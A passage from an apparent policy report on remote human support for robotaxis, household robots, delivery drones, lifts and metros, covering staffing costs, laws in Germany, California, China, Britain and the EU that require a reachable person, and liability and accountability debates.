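The same example also gives the best reason for optimism, because each robot has to deal with only its own 50 oddities and will probably meet most of them within a few months. If a remote operator took ten minutes to sort out each one, the total would be a little over eight hours, or $250 at $30 an hour. This is closer to a one-time setup cost than a permanent wage. Requests would continue when the family moved house, bought a new appliance or had a baby, but the average robot would need much less help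 than a new one.

This depends on the robot remembering what it learns about its own home, and on remote operators being able to solve the problem. According to Road to VR, NEO can't pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things, so even an operator can't use it for some chores.

#### Stopping, and being watched

A vacuum robot can stop where it is, but a humanoid robot is harder to stop safely. A robot on two legs has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright, so cutting the power may make it fall. To reach a minimal risk condition, it therefore has to complete a movement, such as kneeling or sitting down. AI News reports that NEO can do both, but the robot also climbs stairs, where neither is easy. A robot carrying a full glass has to put it down first.

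These movements have to work without a remote person, because a falling robot would hit the ground before anyone could put on a headset. Once the robot is down and its hands are empty, the owner can usually decide when to deal with it. Makers can also reduce the danger through design. NEO, for example, has a soft body and moves slowly.

Remote help in the home raises privacy problems that robotaxis mostly avoid. Cameras on a taxi film public streets, but NEO's operators see people's bedrooms, medicines and children. AI News says the operators work in the United States and the owner must consent each time an operator connects. Owners can also put rooms off limits, and 1X may blur people in the picture.

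Requiring consent slows help, because if NEO gets stuck while its owner is at work, nobody can look through its cameras until the owner agrees. The limits on video could also slow the robot's improvement. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, says owners who share more data get a more useful robot. Households that share the least data might therefore need remote help for longest.

A large pool of operators doesn't solve this problem, and it may mean that a different stranger connects to the robot each session. Owners may want to stop using remote helpers long after the helpers' wages have become trivial, which gives makers of household robots a reason for automating that taxi companies mostly don't have.

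### Delivery drones

Regulators set the number of drones that one person may oversee, so these limits are easier to find than those for ground robots. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires drone delivery companies to hold an air carrier certificate and to get an exemption or waiver to fly beyond the pilot's sight, according to its *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)*.

Waivers to fly drones out of the pilot's sight historically allowed one drone per pilot, according to DroneXL (2026). In March 2026, it reported that the FAA had approved one pilot to fly four Skydio drones at once. Skydio's earlier approvals covered a police department and a power company. The main regulatory question was whether one person could handle the workload safely. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) for Manna Drone Delivery likewise lets a remote pilot operate more than one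 aircraft at a time.

Zipline, which began by delivering medical supplies in Rwanda, reports approval for a ratio of 100 aircraft to one remote pilot. It lists the ratio among its key approvals on a page about its American operations, in slides for a May 2026 aviation event (Zipline, 2026), but doesn't name the regulator that granted it. If the figure is right, the limit for at least one company has risen from one aircraft per pilot to 100.

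That greatly reduces the cost of pilots per drone. Staffing one desk around the clock costs $262,000 a year, which comes to over $65,000 per drone if the pilot oversees four and about $2,600 if the pilot oversees 100. Zipline may not need the full allowance yet. It makes about 3,000 deliveries a day worldwide, and if the average flight took half an hour, only about 60 aircraft would typically be in the air at any moment. One pilot could in theory oversee them all, but Zipline flies in several countries and needs people in each.

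One pilot can oversee many drones partly because the sky contains few surprises. Drones follow planned routes, and Zipline uses a traffic management system to keep aircraft apart. Makers also have to automate the emergency responses, because a drone can't pull over as a pavement robot can, and a pilot overseeing 100 aircraft can't take over one of them in a second or two.

These limits, like the old Chinese rule for robotaxis, apply no matter how rarely the machines need attention, so a higher limit doesn't by itself show that drones need less help. Zipline now wants regulators to let a group of pilots share a larger group of aircraft, which would be closer to Waymo's use of a shared pool of assistants.

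### Lifts and driverless metros

Lifts went through a similar change. An attendant used to ride in each one to work the controls, line the car up with the floor and open the doors. Push-button lifts existed by about 1900, but attendants remained common in large buildings until after the Second World War, partly because many passengers distrusted a lift without one.

Modern lifts usually have an alarm button that connects passengers to building staff or a monitoring centre. The person who answers finds out where the lift is and whether anyone is ill, reassures the passengers, and sends a technician or the fire brigade. This person usually can't move the lift.

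This job needs very few people. Suppose 100,000 lifts each produce one call a month, including accidental presses, and each call takes five minutes. On average about 11 people would be busy, and 15 would be enough under the staffing rule used earlier, or one for nearly 7,000 lifts. The figures are invented, but they show why a building owner hardly notices the cost, which is far lower than that of technicians and repairs.

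Driverless metros are a closer comparison, because a train carries many passengers and a fault can stop a whole line. Kobe in Japan opened an automated line in 1981, and Lille in France followed in 1983. Control room staff watch the trains, adjust the service, talk to passengers who press the alarm, and direct evacuations. If a train won't move, someone goes to it and drives it by hand. In its early years, the Copenhagen Metro had roughly 30 trains and four or five people in its control room, or about seven trains per person. Other staff worked in the stations and on the trains.

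The metro has seven trains per person, far fewer than Waymo's 43 cars per assistant, even though a metro line is much simpler than a city street. It keeps more staff per vehicle because a single stopped train may hold hundreds of passengers in a tunnel and delay every train behind it. So a low number of machines per person can reflect how serious a failure is more than how often the machines fail.

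Metros with drivers also have control rooms, so a driverless metro's control room isn't evidence that automated driving is still unreliable. London's Docklands Light Railway, which opened in 1987, is less automated than a fully driverless metro. Its trains drive themselves, but each carries a member of staff who looks after the doors and passengers and can take the controls.

In both lifts and metros, workers went from operating one machine to being responsible for many. That supports the prediction that somebody will remain on call for fleets of robots even when the robots rarely need advice. It also suggests that the cost per machine can become very small, at least where failures are rare and waiting for help does little harm.

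But neither history shows what happens to a machine that keeps meeting unfamiliar situations. A lift runs in a shaft, and a driverless train runs on a track that barriers, tunnels or platform doors keep clear. By keeping people and obstacles out, engineers prevented most edge cases, so the software didn't have to handle them. A robotaxi company can avoid some difficult streets, and a household robot's owner can clear the floor, but a robot that worked only in prepared places would not be working in the open world.

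## Laws that require a person to be reachable

European law requires every lift to have a two-way link to a rescue service, however rarely the lift breaks down. Several governments now have comparable rules for driverless cars, so companies may have to keep people on call even after their cars no longer need help.

These rules may require a company to maintain a communication link between each car and a remote person, and to give someone the power to approve a manoeuvre or switch the driving system off. They may also limit how many cars one person can cover, or set a time within which the company must answer police and fire crews. If cars stop sending requests, the company will have none to handle, but it will still have to answer calls from police and fire crews.

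### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless cars in approved areas. According to the bill put before the Bundestag, the German parliament, European vehicle-approval law had always assumed a driver. The Act replaces the driver with a technical supervisor, who must be able to switch off the automated driving during a trip and clear the vehicle to carry out a manoeuvre. The supervisor must be a "natural person", which in law means a human being rather than a company.

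When the car can't continue by itself, it proposes a manoeuvre. The supervisor assesses the proposal and clears it if the car has sent enough data to judge the situation and the manoeuvre wouldn't endanger traffic. This is remote assistance, not remote driving, because the car carries out the manoeuvre itself. The supervisor must also switch the system off when the car signals the need, respond to warnings about the car's equipment, and contact the passengers once the car has reached a minimal risk condition.

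Each of these duties begins with a signal from the car, so the supervisor doesn't have to watch the car continuously. A Bundestag committee worded the definition of the minimal risk condition so that either the car or the supervisor can initiate a stop in the safest place possible.

The Act would require a supervisor even for a car that never needed help, though the supervisor would have almost nothing to do. It also requires a stable radio link between the car and the supervisor, and a car that loses the link must bring itself to a minimal risk condition. If a disaster took down the wireless networks, a German fleet would therefore have to stop, even if every car could drive back to the depot unaided.

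Software can prepare the technical supervisor's decisions but can't hold the role. *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), by the trade association Bitkom, proposes allowing a legal person, such as a company, to hold it too. A company would presumably still use employees at first. The present wording rules out software making any of the decisions, but if the law named only the company, that would become an open question.

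The Act doesn't limit how many cars one supervisor may cover. An implementing ordinance, which Verkehrslexikon reproduces, sets further requirements for manufacturers, vehicle keepers and supervisors. Parliament could abolish the role by amending the Act, or European law could replace it. A 2022 paper in the Bundestag's document archive describes the national rules as a framework until the EU introduces harmonised rules.

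### California's thirty-second rule

California has required a communication link between the vehicle and a remote operator since it first allowed driverless testing in 2018. The link had to transmit the vehicle's location and status and let the operator and passengers talk to each other, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

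The California DMV revised its rules in April 2026. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a driverless car to have a link that lets it seek and receive remote support "as applicable", wording that seems to allow a car that needs no support. The company must still monitor the car and the link continuously, over a redundant network, and explain what the car will do if the link fails. The article requires "a system and process" for the monitoring, so software could do it.

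The revised rules also regulate remote staff, but only at companies that use them. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* requires a remote assistant to hold a valid driving licence, though not necessarily a Californian one. The assistant must be able to stop the car, keep it stopped, and follow instructions from emergency crews. A remote driver also needs a DMV permit and a nearly clean driving record, and must have held a licence for three years. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft, defines both as natural persons, so a company that replaced all its assistants with software would have nobody to license or train under these rules.

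California sets no maximum number of cars per assistant. Each company must describe how it assigns requests and how it decides how many assistants must be available. It may assign a request only to someone certified for that type, which could make pooling less efficient. In the earlier illustration, 57 assistants covered an average of 50 simultaneous sessions. If the sessions were split equally among five types and each assistant could handle only one type, the same staffing rule would require 65 assistants. Companies can avoid this increase by certifying assistants for several types.

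#### A human for the emergency services

California's strictest duty comes from AB 1777, a 2024 statute that lawmakers passed after public safety officials in San Francisco complained. Its emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*.

Companies must run a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials whenever their cars are on public roads. In the text on FindLaw, a "remote human operator" must pick up within 30 seconds. Each car also needs a voice device through which officials nearby can reach a human within the same time. The operator must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. (Heavy commercial trucks are exempt from the voice device but not from the telephone line.)

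These requirements apply whether or not the car needs advice. For example, a fire crew may want a capable car to move so that they can lay a hose across the road. Software could move the car, but the statute requires a human to answer the crew's call.

The same statute contains a duty that software can perform alone. Emergency officials can send a company a message that marks out an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. The law does not require a person to send that instruction.

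The telephone line needs more than one person. Suppose emergency crews call a company twice an hour and each call lasts five minutes. With one person on duty, about one call in six would come in while that person was busy. With two people, both would be busy for about one call in 80, and with three, all would be busy for about one in 1,400. If a desk staffed around the clock costs $262,000 a year, as estimated earlier, three desks would cost about $200 per car each year in a fleet of 4,000 and $39,000 per car in a fleet of 20. A small company could save money by having its remote assistants answer the line as well.

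The rules are less clear about what the person who answers must know. The statute requires "situational awareness of all autonomous vehicles on public roads", but nobody could have detailed awareness of 4,000 cars. The DMV's version requires only awareness of "the autonomous vehicle". An operator could probably meet that requirement by opening the car's video when the call comes in, if the software finds the right car quickly enough.

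Reaching a person quickly doesn't guarantee that the road will be cleared. On 4 July, three days after the emergency provisions took effect, Waymo cars blocked junctions around San Francisco's fireworks, several of them with flat batteries.

The DMV can check some of the results because companies must now report how long each stuck car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. They have to report a stop only if someone must retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. Companies could therefore report fewer stops by giving cars remote advice instead of driving them remotely, even if advice took longer.

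Under the 2018 rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. It can now also reduce the company's fleet, operating area or hours. If the company's cars keep blocking fire engines, for example, the DMV could require a test driver or support worker in the car.

The DMV can rewrite its own regulations, but only the state legislature can repeal the 30-second rule.

#### A proposal for immediate help

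Some California lawmakers want to require more of companies, and the state Senate passed SB 1246 by 27 votes to 9. An Assembly committee considered an amended version on 1 July 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026) describes a requirement that companies have enough remote staff to respond immediately to all calls and incidents. Companies would also have to send technicians to the street, and could face a civil action if a car obstructed an emergency for more than 30 minutes.

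No company could guarantee a literally immediate response to every request. In the illustration with 50 simultaneous sessions, a quarter of requests had to wait when there were 57 assistants. Reducing that share to below one in a thousand would take 74 assistants, and a citywide power cut could still overwhelm them. A court or regulator would have to decide how much delay the word "immediately" allows.

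The committee thought such requirements "not unreasonable on their face" but questioned some of the details, such as a rule that a contractor must employ at least 50 technicians. The bill would exclude a small local towing firm, even though it might reach a stranded car sooner.

The technician requirement affects whether the cars will always need human help, because the bill would require people near the cars as well as in a control room, and distant cities can't share street crews.

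The DMV has allowed heavy driverless trucks since April 2026. Under its rules, if emergency crews or traffic officers redirect a truck with no driver aboard, a remote assistant or remote driver "shall follow direction" from them. Unless the DMV changed that wording, even a truck that could interpret a police officer's gestures perfectly would still need a remote person.

### The federal finding on emergency crews

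On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told developers that the agency had documented a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. He gave companies until the end of July to fix the problem. After the deadline, The Next Web reported that the problems remained.

NHTSA demanded that companies keep their cars from getting in the way at emergencies. Companies could try to do this by teaching the cars to understand hand signals, keeping them away from emergencies, or employing more remote staff to move them. A company whose cars never got in the way would satisfy the demand without employing anyone for this purpose.

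The agency may make more detailed rules. Later in July, according to *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026), it said it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles. Tsipursky wants the standards to define what a remote helper may authorise, how the company records each authorisation, and how quickly the company can withdraw the helper's authority. Rules like these would limit what a helper may do without requiring a company to have one.

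Federal standards could also weaken California's rules. Once a federal safety standard covers an aspect of a vehicle's performance, a state can't enforce a different standard for the same aspect. A federal standard for how cars react to emergency crews might override a state rule about the car's behaviour. It is less clear that the standard would override a duty to staff a telephone line, because that duty concerns the company more than the vehicle.

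Little federal law covered remote staff when Senator Markey's office (2026) wrote to the companies in February. No standard limited the delay on the link, and no federal or state law explicitly required remote operators to be sober on duty. Only Florida required them to be in the United States.

Markey compared remote assistants to airline dispatchers, who work on the ground and agree with the captain on each flight's route and altitude. Dispatching is a regulated profession, and dispatchers keep their role no matter how skilled the captain is. If Congress gave remote assistants a similar role in every robotaxi trip, better software wouldn't remove the need for them.

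Congress has also considered a less prescriptive approach. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill, would require manufacturers to make a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a vehicle is safe enough. A company whose safety case relied on remote assistants would have to keep them unless it could make a new case showing that its cars were safe without them.

### China's limit on cars per person

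A legal ratio affects staffing costs more directly than any of these duties. The Chinese transport ministry's trial guidelines of 2023 let fully automated taxis operate with remote safety staff if the city government agreed, with at least one person for every three cars. Under that limit, a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis needs 1,000 people on duty, compared with 57 in the earlier illustration. At the same assumed wage of $30 an hour, the cost rises from 57 cents to $10 for each hour a car operates. (Chinese wages are lower, but the proportion is the same.)

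The limit has since loosened, according to a newsletter passage reproduced by Human Progress. At 20 cars per person, the example fleet would need 150 people. At 100 cars per person, the rule would require 30. Handling the cars' requests for help would take more people than that, so the rule would no longer affect the cost.

While a ratio is in force, the number of people it requires doesn't fall when the cars improve, and software can't count as one of them. But a ministry can revise its guidelines without a vote in the legislature, so a ratio is easier to relax than Germany's statutory requirement for a supervisor. Officials may still be slow to relax it if they want to protect employment, because better cars threaten more taxi drivers' jobs even as they weaken the safety argument for a ratio.

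### Britain, the European Union and the United Nations

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for a licensed operator to be responsible for detecting and responding to problems on journeys with no "user in charge", meaning that nobody in the vehicle could be asked to take over. The operator can be a company, and the Act leaves the detailed conditions to regulations.

The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027 and to issue permits for pilot passenger services before then. The Next Web reported in summer 2026 that Uber and the British company Wayve had approval for supervised rides in London, and that Waymo planned to start a commercial service there by the end of the year.

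The British operator would still be legally responsible for noticing problems even if the cars never needed advice. The regulations will largely determine whether that takes a human in a control room. They could require a certain number of staff, or only require the operator to show that it deals with problems quickly enough. Ministers could change the regulations much more easily than Parliament could repeal the Act.

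The European Union's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles mentions a "remote intervention operator", but only where a vehicle's safety concept includes one. This person may help from outside the vehicle but may not drive it. The regulation doesn't require an operator if the manufacturer can show that the vehicle is safe without one. Member states may still require one, as Germany does, because the regulation covers the vehicle's approval and leaves much of its operation on the road to them.

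The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a United Nations treaty, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Since July 2022, an amendment has allowed an automated driving system to meet that requirement if it complies with the relevant technical rules and the country's own law on its operation. The treaty therefore no longer requires a human, on board or elsewhere.

Traffic laws don't cover robots that work inside homes. The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, comes closer. It requires autonomous mobile machines to have, "where relevant", a function that lets a supervisor receive information and stop the machine remotely. The effect on delivery and household robots will depend on when authorities consider such supervision relevant. For a household robot, an owner with a phone might be enough, and the rule would then create no control-room jobs.

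### Which duties would outlast the need for help

| Rule | If the vehicle never needed help | Could software do it? | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: technical supervisor | Still applies | No | Parliament, or the EU by replacing national law |
| California: link for remote support | May lapse in part | Monitoring, yes | The DMV |
| California: licences and training for remote staff | Lapses if the company has no such staff | Software would need no licence | The DMV |
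| California: answer emergency officials within 30 seconds | Still applies | No | The state legislature |
| California: direct cars away from an area within two minutes | Still applies | Yes | The state legislature |
| NHTSA: stop obstructing emergency crews | Still applies | Yes | NHTSA |
| China: limit on cars per remote person | Still applies | No | The transport ministry |
| Britain: licensed operator | Still applies | Depends on regulations | Parliament, or ministers for the details |
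| EU: remote intervention operator | Lapses if the safety concept has none | Yes, if the vehicle is safe without one | The European Commission |

Only Germany's technical supervisor rule and California's emergency line rule require a human indefinitely by statute, though legislators could change this. China's ratio also requires humans, but it is set in guidance that officials have already relaxed. The EU's approval rules and NHTSA's demand specify outcomes, and Britain hasn't settled whether a human will be required.

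Neither the German nor the Californian statute limits how many cars one person can oversee. Both support the claim that someone will always be on call, but they allow the cost per car to keep falling as fleets grow. Of these rules, only a ratio like China's stops that decline. California's emergency line could also outlast remote assistance, with staff who answer calls from firefighters but no longer help cars decide what to do.

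## Liability and public accountability as reasons to keep a person

Even if software improved until robots no longer needed advice, and governments repealed every law that requires a remote person, some people would still want a human in the control room. They might want someone to answer for the harm a robot does, or someone who can move a robot that is in the way. Companies may have their own reasons, such as the peace of mind that Kyle Vogt wanted to offer passengers.

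### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which it would be unjust to blame anyone. He held that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently. With an ordinary product, we can usually use this test to decide whom to blame. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

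This is harder with a learning machine, because it learns some of its behaviour after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a robot pet that learns to save its battery by galloping and then runs into a child. The manufacturer didn't program the gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect it.

Someone who wants to keep remote staff could build on this idea:

1. When a robot seriously harms someone, a person should be answerable for it.
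2. People are answerable only for what they could foresee and control.
3. Nobody can foresee or control everything that a learning robot does.
4. A remote person who approves the robot's risky decisions does control them.
5. Robots therefore need a remote person, however well they work.

Matthias doesn't draw this conclusion. He says in a note that if every machine could have a human expert to control it, nobody would need the machine. He also gives an example in which a remote person has too little control to deserve blame. A technician on Earth drives a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. A remote assistant with a blurred picture and a few seconds to answer has more control than that technician, but perhaps still not enough to deserve all the blame for a crash.

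Robotaxi companies can also foresee more than the maker of the galloping pet could. Waymo's engineers train and test its software before they send it to the fleet, so they can predict that some cars will misread traffic lights, though not which cars or which lights. Such statistics are enough to blame a company that knowingly releases software that makes too many mistakes, although Matthias thinks they don't help to assign responsibility because they guarantee nothing about a particular case. A household robot that keeps learning in its owner's home is closer to the case that worried Matthias.

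Some harm will remain that even a careful person couldn't have prevented. This already happens when a healthy driver has a first heart attack at the wheel. Matthias notes that society spreads the cost of blameless accidents through insurance and taxes. Adding a remote person who couldn't have prevented the harm would give people someone to blame, but blaming that person would be unfair.

### Liability without a person in the loop

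The law can compensate victims without finding a culprit or requiring anyone in a control room. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays for harm that an automated vehicle causes while driving itself, according to *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). The insurer can limit its payment if somebody modified the vehicle without authorisation or failed to install a required update. Under Swiss law, the car's owner pays first and can then try to recover the money from others, according to UZH DSI's *Autonomous Driving and the Legal Challenges of Allocating Liability* (2026). Bergmann (2026) cites German vehicle keepers as an example of strict liability, under which they may have to pay even if they did nothing wrong.

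American crash victims face laws that vary by state. If a human driver runs a red light, the victim can sue for negligence, which means showing that the driver failed to take reasonable care. If software was driving, the victim may have to bring a product liability claim and prove that the software was defective, which can require experts to analyze it. In Yoshida's *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question*, Koopman calls this route "too heavyweight, too expensive" for individual victims.

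The law professor William Widen and Koopman (2023) suggest a simpler route in *Winning the Imitation Game*. Legislatures would create a legal category called a "computer driver", and the manufacturer would be liable for negligence whenever its system drove in a way that would be negligent in a human. Their model statute, in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (2024), sets the standard at the care expected of an attentive, unimpaired human driver in similar circumstances.

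The victim of a red-light crash would then have to prove only that the car ran the light without a good excuse and that this caused the injury. Nobody would have to find the fault in the software. The manufacturer could still argue that the victim was partly to blame, as a human driver can. States could also keep regulating drivers while the federal government regulated vehicle equipment.

The proposal gives victims a company to sue without requiring a remote person. But a human standard could be too low for a car whose sensors cover every direction at once. If an attentive person would also have hit the victim, the computer driver would not be negligent, even if a better system would have avoided the crash. The victim could still bring a product liability claim, which Koopman and Widen's *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023) would keep for its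 more usual role.

By May 2026, some American courts had imposed strict liability in cases about self-driving cars, but legislatures had adopted neither strict liability nor a "reasonable computer driver" standard, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Self-Driving Vehicles*. The SELF DRIVE Act wouldn't create liability rules or protect companies that comply with it from lawsuits. But companies may not always resist a duty of care. In Center for Auto Safety's *Part 1 with Philip Koopman and William H. Widen*, Widen says Cruise accepted that its vehicles owed other road users a duty of care.

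### Whether a few seconds of advice amounts to control

Another argument for keeping remote staff is that a machine that can kill people should stay under human control. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for it, which they also applied to self-driving cars.

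They call the first condition tracking. The system must respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people behind it, reliably enough that it would have behaved differently if the facts had been different. As an example of failure, they describe software that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background, so it gave the right answers only until someone showed it a husky in the snow.

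The second condition, tracing, is that at least one person who designs or uses the system must be able to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

The argument for a remote person also assumes that control requires a human to make the decision at the time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject this, arguing that people can exercise control earlier, for example when they design the system or build separate lanes that keep it away from cyclists. They also say that being "in the loop" isn't enough, because a person who just presses a button when a light comes on may control very little.

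A remote assistant may help with tracking, but the company would have to check whether they do. Suppose that of every 100 traffic lights cars ask about, 95 are green and five are red. An assistant who always answered "green" would be right 95% of the time but would add no control, because the answer would be the same for a red light. To find out whether its assistants do better than this, the company would have to look at their answers about the five red lights.

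The tracing condition is harder for the assistant to meet. In a few seconds, the assistant may work out the colour of the light but not what the car will do next, or whether the car would reject a wrong answer. If the company has said that assistants don't drive, the assistant may also not expect anyone to hold them responsible for a crash.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how an organisation full of conscientious people can still fail this condition. In their example, a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Similarly, engineers at a robotaxi company might know that the car can't catch every wrong answer but count on the assistants to be right, while the assistants might feel responsible but count on the car to catch their mistakes. Assistants might check less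 carefully if they believed the companies' assurances that the vehicles ignore dangerous advice.

An engineer who understood the software and approved each release could meet the tracing condition without being on duty at night, and so could a manager who decided where the cars may drive. The theory is therefore a good reason to make particular people answerable for a fleet, but a weak reason to keep assistants on shift.

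### When the nearest person takes the blame

A remote operator might also make accountability worse. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can blame a human operator who had little control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator takes the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

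One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps supplying cooling water, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the reading the operators relied on was misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

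The pattern was similar after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and that he might seek charges against the safety driver. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that Volvo's automatic braking was off while Uber's system was driving. Prosecutors never charged Uber, but the safety driver, who had been looking down before the crash, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

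Elish chose her cases to explain the idea of moral crumple zones, so they don't show how often these occur. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians couldn't have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and the manufacturer took the blame. The problem also emerged slowly, so investigators had time to find the cause before most people heard about it. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents.

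A remote assistant's mistake could easily attract this kind of blame. The company's records may show a simple question and a wrong answer, which a journalist can explain in one sentence. It may take months to establish why the car needed to ask. In the Austin school-bus case, however, Senator Markey's office directed its criticism at Waymo, though that is only one case and nobody was hurt.

Koopman advises against holding remote assistants primarily responsible, because a company would then have every reason to blame an employee. He wants companies to answer for their assistants' mistakes, even when the assistants work for a contractor, and to keep records of who took part in each session.

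Widen and Koopman's model statute offers another kind of protection. When a computer hands control to a human driver, the law could not find the human at fault for a certain period. If the period were ten seconds, for example, a crash after four seconds would be the computer's responsibility. The rule would need changes to protect remote assistants, because they never take control of the car. A legislature could instead protect an assistant who had too little time or too poor a picture to answer well.

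### A wrong answer about a red light

Suppose a robotaxi stops at a junction at night because it can't tell whether the light is red. It asks a remote assistant, who wrongly answers that the light is green. The car moves off and hits a cyclist, whose medical costs and lost earnings total $1 million. An overseas contractor employs the assistant, one company operates the taxis, and another made the driving system.

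In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman uses a series of cases to argue that a remote assistant is a driver. He starts with a vehicle that follows a fixed track and has a person on board to work the pedals. If that person drives through a red light, they are clearly the driver. He then moves the person to a remote centre and replaces the pedals with "stop" and "go" buttons. Next, software handles all the traffic lights except those where its confidence is low, and the button presses pass through a machine-learning system that almost always acts on them. Finally, the company changes the person's job title to "remote assistant". Koopman sees no obvious point at which the person stops being a driver.

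His argument shows that responsibility shouldn't depend on a job title. It is less convincing when a car does check the advice, as Waymo's did when it waited for a cyclist. But a car that asks about the colour of a light, like the one that asked about the school bus in Austin, has little to check the answer against.

The cyclist could make a claim against any of four parties.

| Party | The cyclist's argument | Main difficulty |
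|---|---|---|
| Assistant | The answer was careless | May count as an adviser with no duty of care, lives abroad and probably can't pay |
| Contractor | Employers answer for their employees' negligence | The cyclist must usually show that the assistant was negligent, and the contractor is abroad |
| Operator | It trained or supervised its remote staff badly | May argue that the contractor was responsible for that |
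| Manufacturer | Its system drove through a red light | The cyclist may have to prove a defect in the software |

State law affects which of these claims can succeed. Susanna Gallun, an attorney and transport researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told Yoshida that Alabama treats a person who remotely operates a commercial vehicle as its operator. The cyclist could sue that person and their employer there for ordinary negligence. Texas treats the driving system as the operator, so the cyclist would have to bring claims over the product or against the companies behind it. Even in Alabama, a court would have to decide whether answering a question counts as operating a vehicle.

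Koopman says that in Oklahoma, where the law holds the driving system responsible for traffic violations, a fatal mistake by an assistant abroad could leave "literally nobody responsible". That is probably too strong, because a rule about who committed a traffic violation doesn't necessarily settle who must pay for an injury, and victims can sue companies for their own negligence. Greenberg Traurig names the vehicle's manufacturer, the provider of the driving system and the remote operator as potentially at fault. Victims are more likely to face years of expensive argument among these parties than to find nobody to sue.

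Involving a person can prolong the argument over who is liable. Widen and Koopman warn in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* that, without clear rules, complicated human-machine interactions could become a liability shield that deprives victims of compensation they deserve. In the red-light case, the manufacturer would blame the assistant for the wrong answer, and the contractor would blame the car for needing to ask.

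A manufacturer might still be liable for a remote assistant's mistake. *New Theories of Liability Against Vehicle Manufacturers Based on Advanced Safety Features* (Donnelly, 2026) describes Ortiz, a case about missing collision-prevention technology, in which the court held that a driver's negligence may be foreseeable and so doesn't automatically relieve the manufacturer of liability. This reasoning seems to apply even better to a remote assistant, because the manufacturer designed the car to send the assistant questions and must have expected some wrong answers. But the ruling was about a human driver, and it only stopped the manufacturer from winning on that point before trial.

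Koopman would hold the manufacturer liable because the computer accepted bad advice. If the computer couldn't handle the situation, it should have given full control to a qualified human driver. The cyclist would then have one obvious company to sue, and the manufacturer could settle how to share the cost through its contracts with the operator and the contractor.

If the car had guessed that the light was green without asking anyone, the cyclist would have the same claim against the manufacturer, and fewer parties would be arguing over the blame. Compensation is therefore a poor reason to keep the assistant. Performance would be a better reason, if assistants misread fewer lights than the car would on its own.

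### Someone with authority to act

People who share a street with robots never agreed to deal with them. If a robot blocks their way or hurts them, it seems fair that they can have it moved and get an explanation. If this takes a human with authority over the robot, the operator must keep one available.

Passengers already have some access of this kind. Yoshida describes a Tesla robotaxi that got stuck in a construction zone in Austin with a passenger inside. The passenger called a support worker, who said she could see the problem, and the car took about four minutes to get out. The construction workers, who had to move their heavy machines out of its way, also needed someone to talk to, but only the passenger had a call button.

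Software could handle many of these requests. A delivery robot could have a large button that makes it back away, so a wheelchair user wouldn't have to wait for anyone. A person is most useful when the software has failed, for example when the robot's sensors wrongly detect plenty of room to pass. The wheelchair user then needs someone who can overrule the robot or send a crew to move it.

An ordinary customer service line would be enough only if the person who answered could take those steps, rather than just record a complaint. A public regulator couldn't move the robot either, but would be better placed to demand an explanation or restrict a company whose robots kept blocking pavements. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance directly to a company when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule, for example by blocking a junction. According to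 Greenberg Traurig, the notices inform decisions about the company's permits. The notices hold companies to account for their cars' behaviour whether or not they employ remote assistants.

Someone with authority to act should therefore be reachable whenever a robot is in a public place. A fleet that returns to its depot at 6 p.m. needs nobody on call at midnight, unless one of its robots is stranded on a pavement. A household robot usually needs no remote operator, because the people in the home can switch it off and the manufacturer can handle damage claims during office hours.

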